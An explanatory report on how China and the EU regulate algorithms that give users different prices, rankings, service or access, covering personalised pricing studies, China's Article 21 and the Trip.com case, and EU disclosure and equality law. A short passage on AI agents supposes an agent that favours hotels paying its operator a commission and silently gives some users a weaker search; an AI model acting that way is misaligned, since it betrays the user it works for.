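# How China, the European Union, Japan and the United States regulate algorithms that treat users unequally

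## What it means for an algorithm to treat users unequally

Differential treatment means giving two users different prices, terms, rankings, quality of service or access for otherwise identical requests. Shops and hotels did this long before computers, with student discounts and members' rates. Algorithms that set prices and sort offers can do it separately for each customer, often without the customer noticing. China, the European Union, Japan and the United States all regulate the practice to some degree, but they disagree about which differences a firm may make and what it owes the people it treats worse.

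Suppose Ana and Ben ask the same booking service for a room in the same hotel on the same night. Ana sees $140 and Ben sees $155. The hotel is at the top of Ana's list, while Ben has to scroll past eight more expensive ones to reach it. When the payment page fails, Ana gets a person on the phone within a minute and Ben gets a chatbot. Ana can also book a few rooms that Ben is never shown.

Researchers have recorded differences in price and order on real sites like those in the invented example of Ana and Ben. *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (Hannak, Soeller and colleagues, 2014) compared what 16 large American shopping and travel sites showed to more than 300 real people, and then to fake accounts that differed in one feature at a time. In each experiment, the researchers ran one account twice with identical settings to measure ordinary noise, such as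 a stock update. Nine of the sites personalised something. Travelocity took about $15 off roughly one hotel in twenty for people browsing on Apple's mobile devices, without marking the discount on the page. Cheaptickets and Orbitz gave logged-in users a similar discount on a similar share of hotels, but labelled it "Members Only".

Those sites may well have changed since. Hardly anyone outside the firms knows how common such differences are today. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, conceded this about prices in its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), an August draft. In October the FTC (2026) ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to provide information on personalized pricing. Six days earlier, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee,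 had demanded answers from the travel-booking industry among others, according to the committee Democrats' *Pallone Continues Inquiry into Surveillance Pricing Practices* (2026).

### What differs, and on what ground

Ana and Ben's case contains four differences in treatment. The first is price, along with terms such as the deposit or the right to cancel. The second is ranking, which is the order or prominence an algorithm gives to offers, sellers or content. The third is quality of service, which covers speed, thoroughness and whether a human answers. The fourth is access, which is whether the user can see or use something at all.

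Unequal treatment can involve price, ranking or access, and a rule about one may not cover the others. Orbitz once placed more expensive hotels higher in the results for people using Mac computers, and dropped the practice after a month. Each hotel's price stayed the same, but people tend to buy what is near the top of the page, so Mac users could still end up paying more. A law that only compared the prices of individual hotels would not cover this. Ranking can also affect access, because many buyers never see a hotel that is missing from the first page. Hannak and colleagues found that Expedia sorted its visitors into three groups, and that more than 60% of the results shown to one group differed from those shown to the others.

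The reason for unequal treatment matters to the law at least as much as the difference in treatment. A service may treat Ben differently because of something he chose, such as declining a membership, or because of his status, such as being a student, a pensioner or a resident of another country. It may also act on something the system infers about him, such as that he is in a hurry and won't compare prices. The table applies these grounds to the hotel case.

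| What differs | What the user chose | What the user is | What the system infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A members' rate | A student rate | A higher rate for someone judged unlikely to compare |
| Ranking | Results the user sorted by price | Hotels with local-language staff first, by country of residence | Dearer hotels first for someone judged well off |
| Quality of service | A paid plan with a phone line | Shorter support hours for some countries | A chatbot for someone judged a poor prospect |
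| Access | Rooms for paying members only | No bookings by minors | A refusal because of a risk score |

Economists have an older classification that matches this one fairly well, set out in the OECD secretariat's background note *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* (2018). In "versioning", the seller offers several versions at different prices and lets buyers choose, so it needs no information about them. In group pricing, it charges according to a known characteristic. In "perfect" price discrimination, it charges each person the most they would pay. No firm can do this exactly, because it would have to know that amount for every customer, but firms try to get close by inferring it.

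Some cases do not fit neatly under any one ground. Ben chose his Mac, but not as a term of a hotel booking. The site can observe that he uses a Mac, and he is disadvantaged by its guess that Mac owners will spend more. The OECD separates data that people volunteer (a date of birth) from data a firm observes (an operating system, past purchases) and data it infers (income, health, loyalty). Observed data look harmless in a privacy notice, but a firm may use them mainly to make inferences. A user who dislikes a members' rate can join or leave, but a user disadvantaged by an inference usually does not know that there is anything to change.

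### Personalised prices and their neighbours

Personalised pricing means using data about a person or a narrow group to set the price they are charged. For example, a shop might charge more for a coat to a shopper whose browsing history suggests a high income. US statutes often call this surveillance pricing, and *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?* (Novak, 2026) treats that as a hostile name and "personalised pricing" as a neutral name for the same practice. The OECD's definition is narrower because it requires the price to rise with the customer's willingness to pay. Under the wider definition, a regulator does not have to prove what the firm was trying to achieve.

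Dynamic pricing changes a price for everyone as supply, demand or time changes, without using data about the individual buyer. When a concert lets out, for example, a ride home costs more for every passenger on that street. The FTC's draft does not cover such changes, even very local ones. It also excludes insurance and credit, where the price has to reflect the risk each customer poses.

Loyalty discounts are harder to classify. A supermarket that takes a dollar off coffee for cardholders is using membership, and often purchase history, to set a price. Paul Singer, a lawyer whom Novak interviewed, argues that people who take out a card have more or less knowingly agreed to this. That seems right for a published discount open to any member. The argument is weaker when offers vary from member to member, because the same records can be used to charge loyal customers more. The OECD cites a 2012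 *New York Times* report that the supermarkets Safeway and Kroger set higher prices for loyal customers and lower ones for people who switched between brands. The FTC's draft also gives the example of a shopper who mistakes a higher price, based on information about disposable income, for a reward.

Finally, a firm may run a random price test, showing different prices to randomly chosen people to learn how buyers respond. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) documents a large one at Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company. The advocacy group and its partners had volunteers add the same goods from the same store to their carts at the same time. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington appeared at five prices between $3.99 and $4.79, and about three quarters of all the items had more than one price. The researchers checked whether age, race, gender, income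 or past use of Instacart explained who saw higher prices, and found only small differences that could be due to chance. This is decent evidence that the prices were assigned at random, but it is not conclusive, because only 193 of the 437 participants supplied usable data and they were not a representative sample. Fortune (2025) reported that Instacart announced the end of the programme in December 2025.

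One shopper alone can't tell a random test from a personalised price. To tell them apart from outside, many people have to check the price at once, and something has to be known about who they are. In 2000 an Amazon customer deleted the site's cookies, the small files by which a website recognises a returning visitor, and noticed that the price of a DVD fell. Amazon said it was running a random test and refunded those who had overpaid. Hannak and colleagues describe what appears to be the same episode as personalised pricing for frequent shoppers.

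The two practices are also connected, because varying prices at random produces the kind of data a firm needs to estimate what a customer would be willing to pay. The firm never observes that amount, only whether the customer bought at the price shown. According to the OECD note, the firm has to estimate the amount statistically from those decisions and from what it knows about the people who made them.

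### Profiling, protected traits and indirect discrimination

The estimating step is a form of profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as reliability or willingness to pay. The OECD gives the example of the American retailer Target, which computed "pregnancy scores" for its customers and sent coupons for baby products to those who scored high. Profiling can affect users without changing prices. Durbin (2026), in *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*, reported a hypothetical example from the FTC in which a site profiles a shopper as a new parent and shows them the more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results.

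A protected trait is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law forbids as a basis for unequal treatment. The list of protected traits varies by country and sector, so unequal treatment that is illegal in lending may be legal in retail.

Few firms would write race into a pricing formula, so indirect discrimination is more likely. Indirect discrimination, which US law calls disparate impact, occurs when a neutral-looking rule puts people with a protected trait at a disadvantage. The OECD cites a 2012 *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found companies, including the office-supplies chain Staples, adjusting prices by factors such as location and distance from a rival's store. If a firm raises prices wherever no competitor is near, and competitors are scarce in the neighbourhoods where an ethnic minority lives, members of that minority will pay more on average, even though the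 formula does not include ethnicity and its designers may never have thought of it. Legal systems that recognise indirect discrimination usually let the firm defend such a rule by giving a good enough reason for it, and much of the dispute is then about that reason.

### Consumers and business users

Ben is a consumer. The hotel is a business user, meaning a seller, restaurant or developer that reaches consumers through a platform. When the booking service moves the hotel from first place to ninth, it treats both of them unequally. Ben gets a worse list than someone else, and the hotel loses bookings to its neighbours.

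The law may protect only one of them. Consumer protection law covers dealings between firms and the public, so it helps Ben but not the hotel, which has to rely on competition law or special rules on platforms. The OECD found it often unclear whether competition rules against discrimination protect consumers. Hannak and colleagues give the example of a 1936 US statute against price discrimination, which covers manufacturers and distributors but doesn't restrict what shops charge the public. A country can therefore have strict rules on unequal treatment by platforms that don't protect Ben.

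### Four legal techniques

Legislators keep returning to four instruments, and often combine them in one statute.

A law that bans unequal treatment outright must specify which differences it forbids. A legislature can forbid differences based on a particular ground, as equality law does with race, or made by a particular method, such as using personal data to set prices. China forbids "unreasonable" differences, which leaves officials and judges to decide which differences are reasonable. In the United States, IAPP's *FTC proposes enforcement policy on personalized pricing tools* (2026) reports bans on personalised pricing in Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, and similar proposals in 24 states.

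A disclosure rule lets a firm treat users differently as long as it tells them. The FTC's draft would require firms to disclose that a price is personalised, on what basis, and from which types of data, wherever customers would expect a uniform price. The agency reasons that shoppers who know this can switch to private browsing, try another shop or decide not to buy. Grace Gedye of the advocacy group Consumer Reports, quoted by IAPP, welcomed the draft but asked for a ban, arguing that shoppers should not have to read a disclosure on every item to avoid paying more.

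A right to opt out lets the user refuse personalisation and receive the standard version. This constrains design, because the firm must keep a standard version running. The right is useful only if the user knows about it, and the standard price may be higher than the personalised one.

The remaining technique is to impose a duty of fair dealing on powerful firms, for instance to explain how a ranking works or to treat comparable sellers alike. Such firms get this duty because customers can leave an unfair corner shop but may have no alternative to a dominant platform. One limit is that the duty does not apply to firms below the threshold of power. The OECD notes another limit in ordinary competition law, which is that several countries either do not prohibit dominant firms from exploiting their customers or rarely investigate it.

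### Agents and tiers

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user, such as searching, booking or buying. If Ana and Ben each send an agent to find the room, the agents themselves can treat them unequally. A tiered agent gives users different capability, speed, price, permissions or loyalty according to what they pay, who they are or what the system infers about them. Permissions are what the agent may do without asking the user, such as spending up to a limit. Loyalty is how far the agent puts its user's interests first. For example, one agent may search the whole market for its user, while another favours hotels that pay its operator a commission.

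A chosen tier is a published plan that the user picks. For example, Ana might pay $15 a month for a plan whose agent books a room and rebooks it if the price falls, while the free plan only searches. Economists call this versioning, and the provider needs to know only that Ana paid.

An inferred tier is one the system assigns from data about the user. Ben has the same $15 plan as Ana, but the system predicts from his old phone and history of cheap bookings that he will never buy anything more. It sends his requests to a smaller model, which checks five hotels while Ana's checks fifty. Both pay the advertised price, but Ben gets a worse search and has nothing to compare it with because he never sees Ana's results.

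## China's ban on unreasonable differences between consumers

When a platform charges customers more because it knows them well, Chinese shoppers call it *dashuju shashu*, literally "big data killing familiar customers". *Platform Algorithm Abuse in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Fu, 2025) repeats examples that the China Consumers Association published in August 2024. One hotel-booking platform charged its gold members more than its ordinary members. A ride-hailing app quoted "diamond members" higher fares than new users. Three accounts were shown prices more than 900 yuan (about $130) apart for the same class of seat on the same flight.

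People join loyalty schemes to pay less, so the anger at these examples is understandable. Other customers lost out too, including owners of expensive phones and people whose purchase records suggested a large budget, according to Paul Triolo of the Paulson Institute in DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021). (DigiChina is a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.) In a 2020 survey by researchers at the Nandu media group, 73% of respondents opposed the practice, according to a Chinese legal commentary that CSIS, a Washington think tank, published in translation. In the same survey, 20% named the practice as their chief concern about platforms, while 50% named the misuse of personal data.

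Supporters of a ban argue mainly from a consumer's right to fair trade. A platform that privately estimates the most each buyer will pay has an advantage the buyer can't see or bargain against, so they consider the trade unfair even if the buyer accepted the price. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, also cited harm to the public, listing the practice alongside algorithmic discrimination and induced addiction as a threat to market order and social fairness. The ban had a competition motive too, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Algorithms Become a Point of Emphasis in China's Antitrust Efforts* places it within Beijing's campaign to control its technology giants. None of these reasons depends on showing that personalised prices leave consumers worse off on average, which economists dispute.

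### The 2022 provisions

The CAC and three other government bodies included the ban in a set of rules for algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. The English text is DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Despite the title, the rules cover more than recommendation. Article 2 covers five types of algorithm that provide information to users within mainland China: those that generate or synthesise content, push personalised items, rank and select, filter search results, and dispatch or make decisions. The rules can therefore apply to a chatbot, a hotel list, the system that assigns a driver to a passenger and, based on the wording, an AI agent that generates its answers.

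Article 21 bans providers that sell products or services to consumers from using algorithms to treat those consumers differently on the basis of their "tendencies, trading habits and other such characteristics". It also requires these providers to protect consumers' right to fair trade. The article does not protect business users, and it names no protected trait. The Chinese word translated as "tendencies" is closer to "preferences". The words "other such" leave the list open, so a regulator could probably add the phone a person uses or an estimate of their income.

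The difference must concern "trading conditions such as trading prices". Delivery fees, deposits and cancellation rights seem to fit this description. Ranking and speed of service fit less well, because buyers don't usually agree to them as terms of a purchase. The treatment must also be "unreasonable", which the provisions don't define. The article also refers to "other such unlawful activities", which ties it to prohibitions elsewhere in Chinese law. It doesn't depend on the provider's size or on whether the consumer knew about the difference.

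An earlier version also prohibited "discriminatory or biased user tags", the labels that a platform attaches to a person to choose what to show them. The final version dropped this prohibition. The commentary that CSIS translated supports the deletion, calling the phrase too broad and elastic to apply. The same objection could be made to "unreasonable", which the final version kept.

Article 17 gives users some control over their profiles. A provider must offer either a version that does not target individual characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendation off, and must stop recommending immediately if the user switches it off. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags that describe them. Where an algorithm has a major influence on a user's rights and interests, the provider must give an explanation. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, commenting on the 2021 draft,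 doubted that deleting tags would change much on a service like the video app Douyin, where tags play a small part in selecting content. Viewing time and past clicks matter at least as much. Toner also expected few people to switch off the feature that makes the app enjoyable. As with other opt-outs, the version without personalisation may also cost more.

Article 14 prohibits manipulating search rankings. Whether that covers a hotel site that shows Mac users more expensive rooms first depends on how the article is read, and translations differ. DigiChina's version treats manipulating rankings and influencing public opinion as separate offences. In the version CSIS published, a provider breaks the rule only if it manipulates rankings in order to sway online opinion or escape supervision. The Chinese sentence has no "or" between the part about rankings and the part about opinion, which favours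 the narrower reading. If that reading is right, the article is about hot-search lists and propaganda, and mostly does not cover commercial steering.

The penalties are modest. A provider that breaks Article 14 or Article 17 faces a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses or the case is serious, it faces a suspension of updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). The draft had set the maximum at 30,000 yuan, which Rogier Creemers of Leiden University called minimal for companies with billions in turnover. The provisions set no fine for breaches of Article 21, the ban itself. Article 32 refers the authorities to other laws and rules, so the penalties for breaking the ban depend on those.

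### Dominance, knowledge and "same conditions"

Four other instruments regulate the same conduct, each with a different trigger. The table sets them beside Article 21.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it prohibits or requires | Does the consumer's knowledge matter? | Must trading conditions be the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Monopoly Law, with the 2021 platform guidelines | Firms with a dominant market position | No unequal treatment without a valid reason, where it restricts competition | No | Yes |
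| E-commerce Law, Article 18 | Online sellers and platforms | Personalised results must come with an option that ignores personal characteristics | No | Not relevant |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Anyone making automated decisions with personal data | No unreasonable differences in price or other trading conditions | Not for the ban, though decisions must be transparent | Not stated |
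| 2022 provisions, Article 21 | Providers of algorithmic recommendation that serve consumers | No unreasonable differences in price or other trading conditions | No | Not stated |
| 2024 consumer regulations, Article 9 | Businesses selling to consumers | No different prices for the same goods or services | Yes: the ban covers only differences the consumer does not know about | Yes |

Dominance is the hardest of these triggers to prove. An authority usually has to define a market, show that the firm dominates it and show that the unequal treatment harmed competition. A mid-sized travel app that overcharges its regular customers is not dominant, so the rule does not apply to it. That gap explains much of the later legislation, since neither the data protection law nor the 2022 provisions require market power. The data protection law also has the largest penalties of the rules that apply to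 ordinary firms, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in grave cases. Its Article 24 bans unreasonable price differences and, like the E-commerce Law, gives people a right to marketing that is not targeted at them.

The 2024 consumer regulations, by contrast, let a business charge two people different prices for the same thing under the same conditions as long as both know. A booking site that announced on its payment page that it charges Mac users 5% more would have a good defence under these regulations. It could still breach Article 24 or Article 21, because a disclosed difference may be unreasonable. Whether China's system acts as a ban or a disclosure rule therefore depends on which instrument an official or claimant relies on.

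How much a consumer must know is unsettled. A consumer who reads "prices may vary" in the terms of service learns nothing about their own price. If consumers must know that they are paying more than others, very few firms would meet the condition voluntarily.

### What makes a difference unreasonable

The Anti-Monopoly Commission of the State Council gives the fullest official guidance in its antitrust guidelines for the platform economy, *国务院反垄断委员会关于平台经济领域的反垄断指南* (2021). Under Article 17, two customers are in the same position when no difference in transaction security, transaction cost, credit standing, stage of trade or transaction duration materially affects the deal.

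The article's next sentence provides that differences in customers' private information, transaction history, individual preferences or consumption habits do not make their conditions different. A platform can't argue that Ana's and Ben's conditions differ because Ben always books in a hurry. It can argue that they differ because Ben has a record of not paying, since credit standing is on the list, or because he wants a one-month contract and Ana has signed for a year.

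A dominant platform may justify unequal treatment even where conditions are the same. The guidelines accept terms that fit a customer's actual needs and follow legitimate trade custom, offers to new users for a reasonable period, and random transactions under fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory platform rules. They also accept any other reason the firm can prove.

Giving new customers 20 yuan off produces the same two prices as charging regulars 20 yuan more. The guidelines distinguish the two by time, because an introductory discount ends and the newcomer then pays what everyone else pays. A platform that kept offering new discounts to everyone except its regulars would be hard to defend on this ground, though the guidelines do not state how long a reasonable period is. A Chinese platform running a price test like Instacart's could try to rely on the exception for randomness, but it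 would need published, neutral rules, and the consumer regulations might still require it to tell shoppers.

The market regulator refined the list in its *互联网平台反垄断合规指引*, the antitrust compliance guidelines for internet platforms, which Gibson Dunn's *Antitrust in China* dates to 13 February 2026. The guidelines warn dominant platforms against using algorithms to estimate users' ability to pay, "stickiness" (how unlikely they are to leave) or price sensitivity from their purchase histories, devices and usage habits, and then setting prices accordingly. The reference to stickiness reflects the older complaint about the treatment of loyal customers. Under the guidelines, platforms normally cannot excuse such pricing by claiming that they are doing what competitors do, following consumer trends, protecting price stability or preserving the integrity of their platform.

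Neither document directly binds anyone on the meaning of Article 21. The 2026 guidelines are expressly voluntary, and both documents concern dominant firms. Still, a regulator deciding whether a smaller firm's prices are "unreasonable" has no better official list of justifications to start from, and it would be odd to hold a small firm to a stricter standard than a dominant one. A smaller platform can therefore very probably rely on at least the justifications open to a dominant one.

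### The Trip.com case

The most cited lawsuit predates most of these rules. Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026) recounts that in July 2020 a woman surnamed Hu booked a lake-view room at a Hilton through Trip.com, the travel company known in China as Ctrip. Hu, a long-standing customer in one of its top membership tiers, paid nearly 2,900 yuan ($415), but the invoice at checkout showed just under 1,400. In 2021 a court in Zhejiang province ordered Trip.com to refund the difference and pay a total of nearly 4,800 yuan.

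The court ruled against Trip.com on the ground of fraud. Trip.com had promised its top members preferential prices, and the court held that it had shown Hu a false price about twice the real one. Chinese consumer law allows triple damages for fraud, and the award was a little over three times the overcharge of roughly 1,500 yuan. Neither Article 24 nor Article 21 was in force when Hu made the booking.

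The ruling is weaker evidence of big-data price discrimination than its reputation suggests. Sixth Tone describes it as often cited as China's first judicial recognition of the practice, but Hu's invoice showed only that the hotel's price was lower than Trip.com's. It did not show what Trip.com charged other users that day, or whether Hu's profile affected the markup. An agent that doubled the price for everyone while promising a discount would have lost the same case. Most claimants also lack a document like Hu's that shows another price for comparison.

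### The rules of 2026

Two new sets of binding rules took effect in 2026. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued the first, *网络交易平台规则监督管理办法* (2025), jointly with the CAC. It governs how trading platforms write and apply their own rules, and has been in force since 1 February. Article 31 forbids platforms from using those rules to set different prices, without the consumer's knowledge, for the same goods or services under the same trading conditions.

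The rule is narrower than the flat ban some press reports suggested. Xin's *China tightens oversight of online platform rules, curbs price discrimination* leaves out the condition about knowledge, and Sixth Tone describes a prohibition on using profiling to offer different prices to different users. Violators face penalties under the Consumer Rights Protection Law, which allows fines of up to ten times the unlawful gains, or up to 500,000 yuan if there are none.

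Merchants get stronger protection than consumers. Article 28 bars price discrimination between business users with equal trading conditions, with no exception for differences they know about. A platform may sell better plans to paying members, but Article 32 bars it from changing its rules during the agreed term to collect extra fees or reduce benefits.

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, issued the second set of rules, which deals directly with prices, together with the market regulator and the CAC. The rules apply for five years from 10 April 2026. According to PPC Land's *China mandates new rules targeting platform pricing and behavioral tracking compliance*, Article 15 repeats the test in the 2024 consumer regulations and lists willingness to pay, ability to pay, preferences and consumption habits as forbidden inputs. It binds merchants as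 well as platforms, and the rules also cover companies selling through their own websites. Article 8 requires a platform that charges different prices to consumers with different trading conditions to publish its rules prominently. If prices change with time or demand, the platform must explain which factors change them.

Allen & Gledhill's *China's new internet platform pricing rules* (2026) adds that "pricing conduct" includes subsidies, so a platform can't avoid the rules by keeping the list price uniform and varying the coupons. Paid rankings must carry an advertising label. China Daily's *Pricing law overhaul to ensure fair competition* (2025) reported a draft amendment to the Price Law that would put similar language into statute, barring unfair pricing through data, algorithms, technology or rules.

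### Enforcement, and the problem of proof

So far, regulators have relied more on pressure than on punishment. On 7 January 2026, the day regulators announced the platform rulebook measures, Shanghai's internet regulator called in more than 20 social media and e-commerce companies to discuss making their algorithms more transparent. Several, including Dewu and Pinduoduo, later promised steps against price discrimination. On 9 April the three agencies behind the pricing rules met platforms again. China Daily reported that the agencies had found price-compliance problems at some platforms and demanded immediate corrections, but it did not report how many of the problems involved personalised prices.

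The large fines that spring were for other conduct. CMS's *China regulatory update* records 3.6 billion yuan in penalties on seven platforms on 17 April, for food safety failures such as not checking restaurants' licences. Officials were at least as worried about platforms pushing prices too low as about overcharging. Kong (2026), in *向平台价格“内卷”说“不”*, an article in the *People's Daily* against price wars on platforms, describes a restaurant that received 1.25 yuan from an 18-yuan order of dumplings. Allen & Gledhill place the April rules in this campaign against destructive price competition, which has the same enforcers as the ban on overcharging regular customers.

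Court cases are scarce too. Fu assembled 20 typical cases from 2021 to 2024 by searching Chinese judgment databases, and sorted them by conduct. Seven concerned platforms forcing merchants to deal exclusively with them, six fake traffic, three excessive data scraping, two personalised recommendations and two malicious price comparison. No category covers charging customers different prices, partly because the search terms included "online unfair competition", which brings up disputes between companies. Consumers have sued in other cases. In one that Fu cites, a customer sued Beijing Sankuai, which operates the food-delivery company Meituan, complaining that people in the same housing community paid different delivery fees for identical meals.

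The delivery case shows why such claims are hard to prove. Two neighbours rarely order at the same second, so a platform can attribute a difference in their prices to demand, and dynamic pricing based on demand is lawful. To rebut this, the customer would need to compare prices across many users, as in any outside test of personalised pricing. Fu describes platform pricing as a black box that lets operators manipulate prices in ways no one can verify.

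Regulators are better placed than customers to prove unequal pricing. The platform rulebook measures require companies to give inspectors truthful data and technical help, and the pricing rules require them to keep price and transaction records. With those records, an inspector can compare the prices shown to everyone who viewed a room at noon and check whether they varied with users' profiles. Such checks would answer much of the objection that unequal pricing is hard to prove, but the meetings and promises of early 2026 give little sign of how often inspectors carry them out.

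The objection that "unreasonable" is too vague has some merit. Even after the new measures came out, Tide News, a Chinese outlet, called for more workable criteria to separate illegal price discrimination from legitimate promotions. A vague word has some advantages, because a precise list of banned techniques would encourage companies to find new ones. Guo Ru, a product manager who has become a popular adviser on beating pricing algorithms, told Sixth Tone that open price differences would largely disappear, since users can document them with screenshots. Guo expected platforms to turn to coupons instead, large for new users and small for existing ones. An open standard can cover such coupons, but it leaves honest companies unsure how generous a welcome coupon may be, and for how long.

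Guo also said that most of this targeting never changes a price. Instead, the platform recommends products that match what it estimates a person is willing to pay, and the match improves as it collects more data. If ranking is not a "trading condition", Article 21 does not cover this, and the user's remedy is the switch in Article 17. Disclosure may not fill the gap either. Cui Lili, a professor at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics quoted in Cheng's *China moves to rein in algorithmic pricing with new platform rules*, warned that platforms could comply with the disclosure rules and still withhold the information that really affects prices.

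## European consumer law on personal prices and shopping agents

The European Union has no general ban on personalised pricing. A booking site may charge Ben €155 and Ana €140 for the same room as long as it tells them that an algorithm personalised their prices, does not manipulate them into paying, and does not sort them by a legally protected trait. EU law generally leaves sellers free to set prices and regulates how they deal with buyers, so a European official would mostly ask how the firm arrived at the difference and what the customer knew, while a Chinese official would ask whether the difference was reasonable.

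These conditions come from separate laws, each with gaps. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a Digital Fairness Act to fill some of these gaps. It would restrict personalised prices for minors and vulnerable people, and set the EU's first rules for AI agents that buy things for consumers. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions and may change or reject any part of it.

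### The notice that a price is personal

The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 lists what traders must tell consumers before they commit to a distance contract, today usually made online. Since 28 May 2022, an amendment adding point (ea) to Article 6(1) has required traders to disclose, where applicable, that they personalised the price on the basis of automated decision-making. Legislators explained in the preamble that firms can profile people to assess their purchasing power, and that buyers who know this can take the risk into account.

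The duty covers prices set for categories of consumers as well as for individuals, so a site that charges more to people it has classed as unlikely to compare prices must give them the notice. It does not cover dynamic pricing.

The notice can be very short. The trader doesn't have to reveal whether personalisation raised or lowered the price, by how much, what data it used or what other people pay, and it doesn't have to offer a standard price. The same sentence would satisfy the duty beside both Ana's €140 and Ben's €155. The FTC's draft policy in the United States would require firms to disclose more. The EU notice can also come early, because personalisation is not on Article 8(2)'s list of what a website must show immediately before the consumer places an order.

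Consumer authorities have persuaded at least one firm to disclose more than the directive requires. In March 2024 the Commission announced that the dating app Tinder had promised to tell users when an algorithm personalises a discount and why they are getting it, for instance because they had shown no interest in the premium service at the standard rate. Tinder also promised not to vary prices by age without telling users first. An investigation led by the Dutch and Swedish authorities had found that Tinder was personalising prices without telling them. The case suggests that a firm can't avoid the duty to disclose by keeping a single list price and varying the discounts. But Tinder's promise to give reasons was negotiated, and the directive does not require other firms to do the same.

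Random price tests like Instacart's probably fall outside the duty, because a price assigned by chance is hard to call personalised. A price that an employee sets after looking through a customer's file is personalised but not automated.

The directive's information duties also do not apply to passenger transport, package holidays, healthcare, gambling or the rental of homes, and the notice is required only for distance contracts and those made away from the trader's premises. Ana has a right to the notice if she books a hotel room on its own, but not for the flight, the ride from the airport, or the same room sold as part of a package. A supermarket that personalises prices at the till through its loyalty app does not have to notify her under this article either. These gaps are odd, because people most often suspect personalised pricing in travel and groceries. Since June 2026 a separate,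 parallel duty has covered financial services sold at a distance, and since November 2026 lenders have had to tell consumers when automated processing of personal data produced a credit offer.

### When a personal price is unfair

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 supplements these specific duties. It applies in every sector, both in shops and online, so it also covers the flights and purchases at supermarket tills that the notice requirement does not.

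Under Article 5(2), a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence (the skill and care that consumers can expect from an honest trader) and materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour, or is likely to. A distortion is material if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads to a choice they would not otherwise have made. An authority doesn't have to apply this test if the practice is misleading or aggressive under Articles 6 to 9, or is on a blacklist of practices that are always unfair.

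A price does not fail this test just because it is high or differs from someone else's. Suppose the booking site infers that Ben is in a hurry and adds €15. If it also falsely tells him that only one room is left, that claim is misleading and he has a strong case. If it adds the €15 without telling him, he has to argue that it left out information he needed and that he would have looked elsewhere if he had known. This argument should succeed for a hotel room, because the site has also broken the duty to give notice. For a flight, the airline could reply that legislators deliberately left transport out of that duty. Ben could answer that the fairness rules exist to cover such gaps, but the outcome is uncertain.

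The directive judges a practice by its effect on an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. That standard is demanding for someone facing a system that has analysed data on their habits. The EU's Court of Justice softened it in November 2024 in *Compass Banca*, an Italian case about loans sold together with insurance, by accepting that cognitive biases can impair even the average consumer's judgement. The European consumer federation BEUC wants legislators to rewrite the definition and lists this demand first in its checklist *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (BEUC, 2026).

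Article 5(3) offers stronger protection to people who are especially vulnerable to a practice because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. They must form a clearly identifiable group, and the trader must reasonably be able to foresee the effect on them. The group requirement suits profiling badly, because profiling can target one person at a vulnerable moment without identifying any group. In its 2021 guidance on the directive, the Commission tried to extend the rules to such cases. One example is a trader that learns that events in a teenager's personal life have left them in a vulnerable mood, and times emotional advertisements for that moment.

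### Race, sex and nationality

Disclosure does not excuse a price that depends on a protected trait. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 forbids discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin in the supply of goods and services to the public. It also forbids indirect discrimination, unless the firm can show that its rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the firm has to prove that there was none. The burden of proof does not shift in this way for a Chinese shopper suing over delivery fees. A European claimant still has to find the initial facts, usually by comparing many customers.

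The Court of Justice applied these rules to a whole neighbourhood in the *CHEZ* judgment of 2015. A Bulgarian electricity company had mounted meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, too high for residents to read, but less than two metres up elsewhere. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. Anelia Nikolova, a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma, complained, and the Court held that the directive could protect her because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. It left the final decision to the Bulgarian court but made clear that the practice might be discrimination. An online shop that charges more in certain postcodes may also be discriminating if the postcodes follow ethnic lines.

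A 2004 directive requires equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services, with some room for justified differences. It barred insurers from letting a customer's sex affect premiums, but Article 5(2) allowed member states to make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged the exception. In March 2011 the Court struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012, reasoning that an exception with no end date worked against the equal treatment the directive was meant to achieve. Insurers therefore may not base premiums on a customer's sex even when it accurately predicts risk.

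Insurers may still use other factors that correlate with sex. Under the Commission's guidelines on the judgment, they may charge a higher motor premium for a larger engine even if more men drive such cars, because engine size itself affects the risk. They may not base the premium on the driver's height or weight, which would be little more than a proxy for sex. This distinction is hard to apply to a pricing model trained on thousands of variables, because many of them will partly reflect risk and partly act as proxies for sex.

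EU law has no general ban on businesses discriminating against customers by religion, disability, age or sexual orientation when they sell goods and services. The Commission proposed one in 2008, but member states have never agreed on it. National laws often go further. In 2018 a Finnish equality tribunal stopped the lender Svea Ekonomi from using a scoring system that counted a person's sex, age, first language and place of residence. The lender had refused credit to a man who would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

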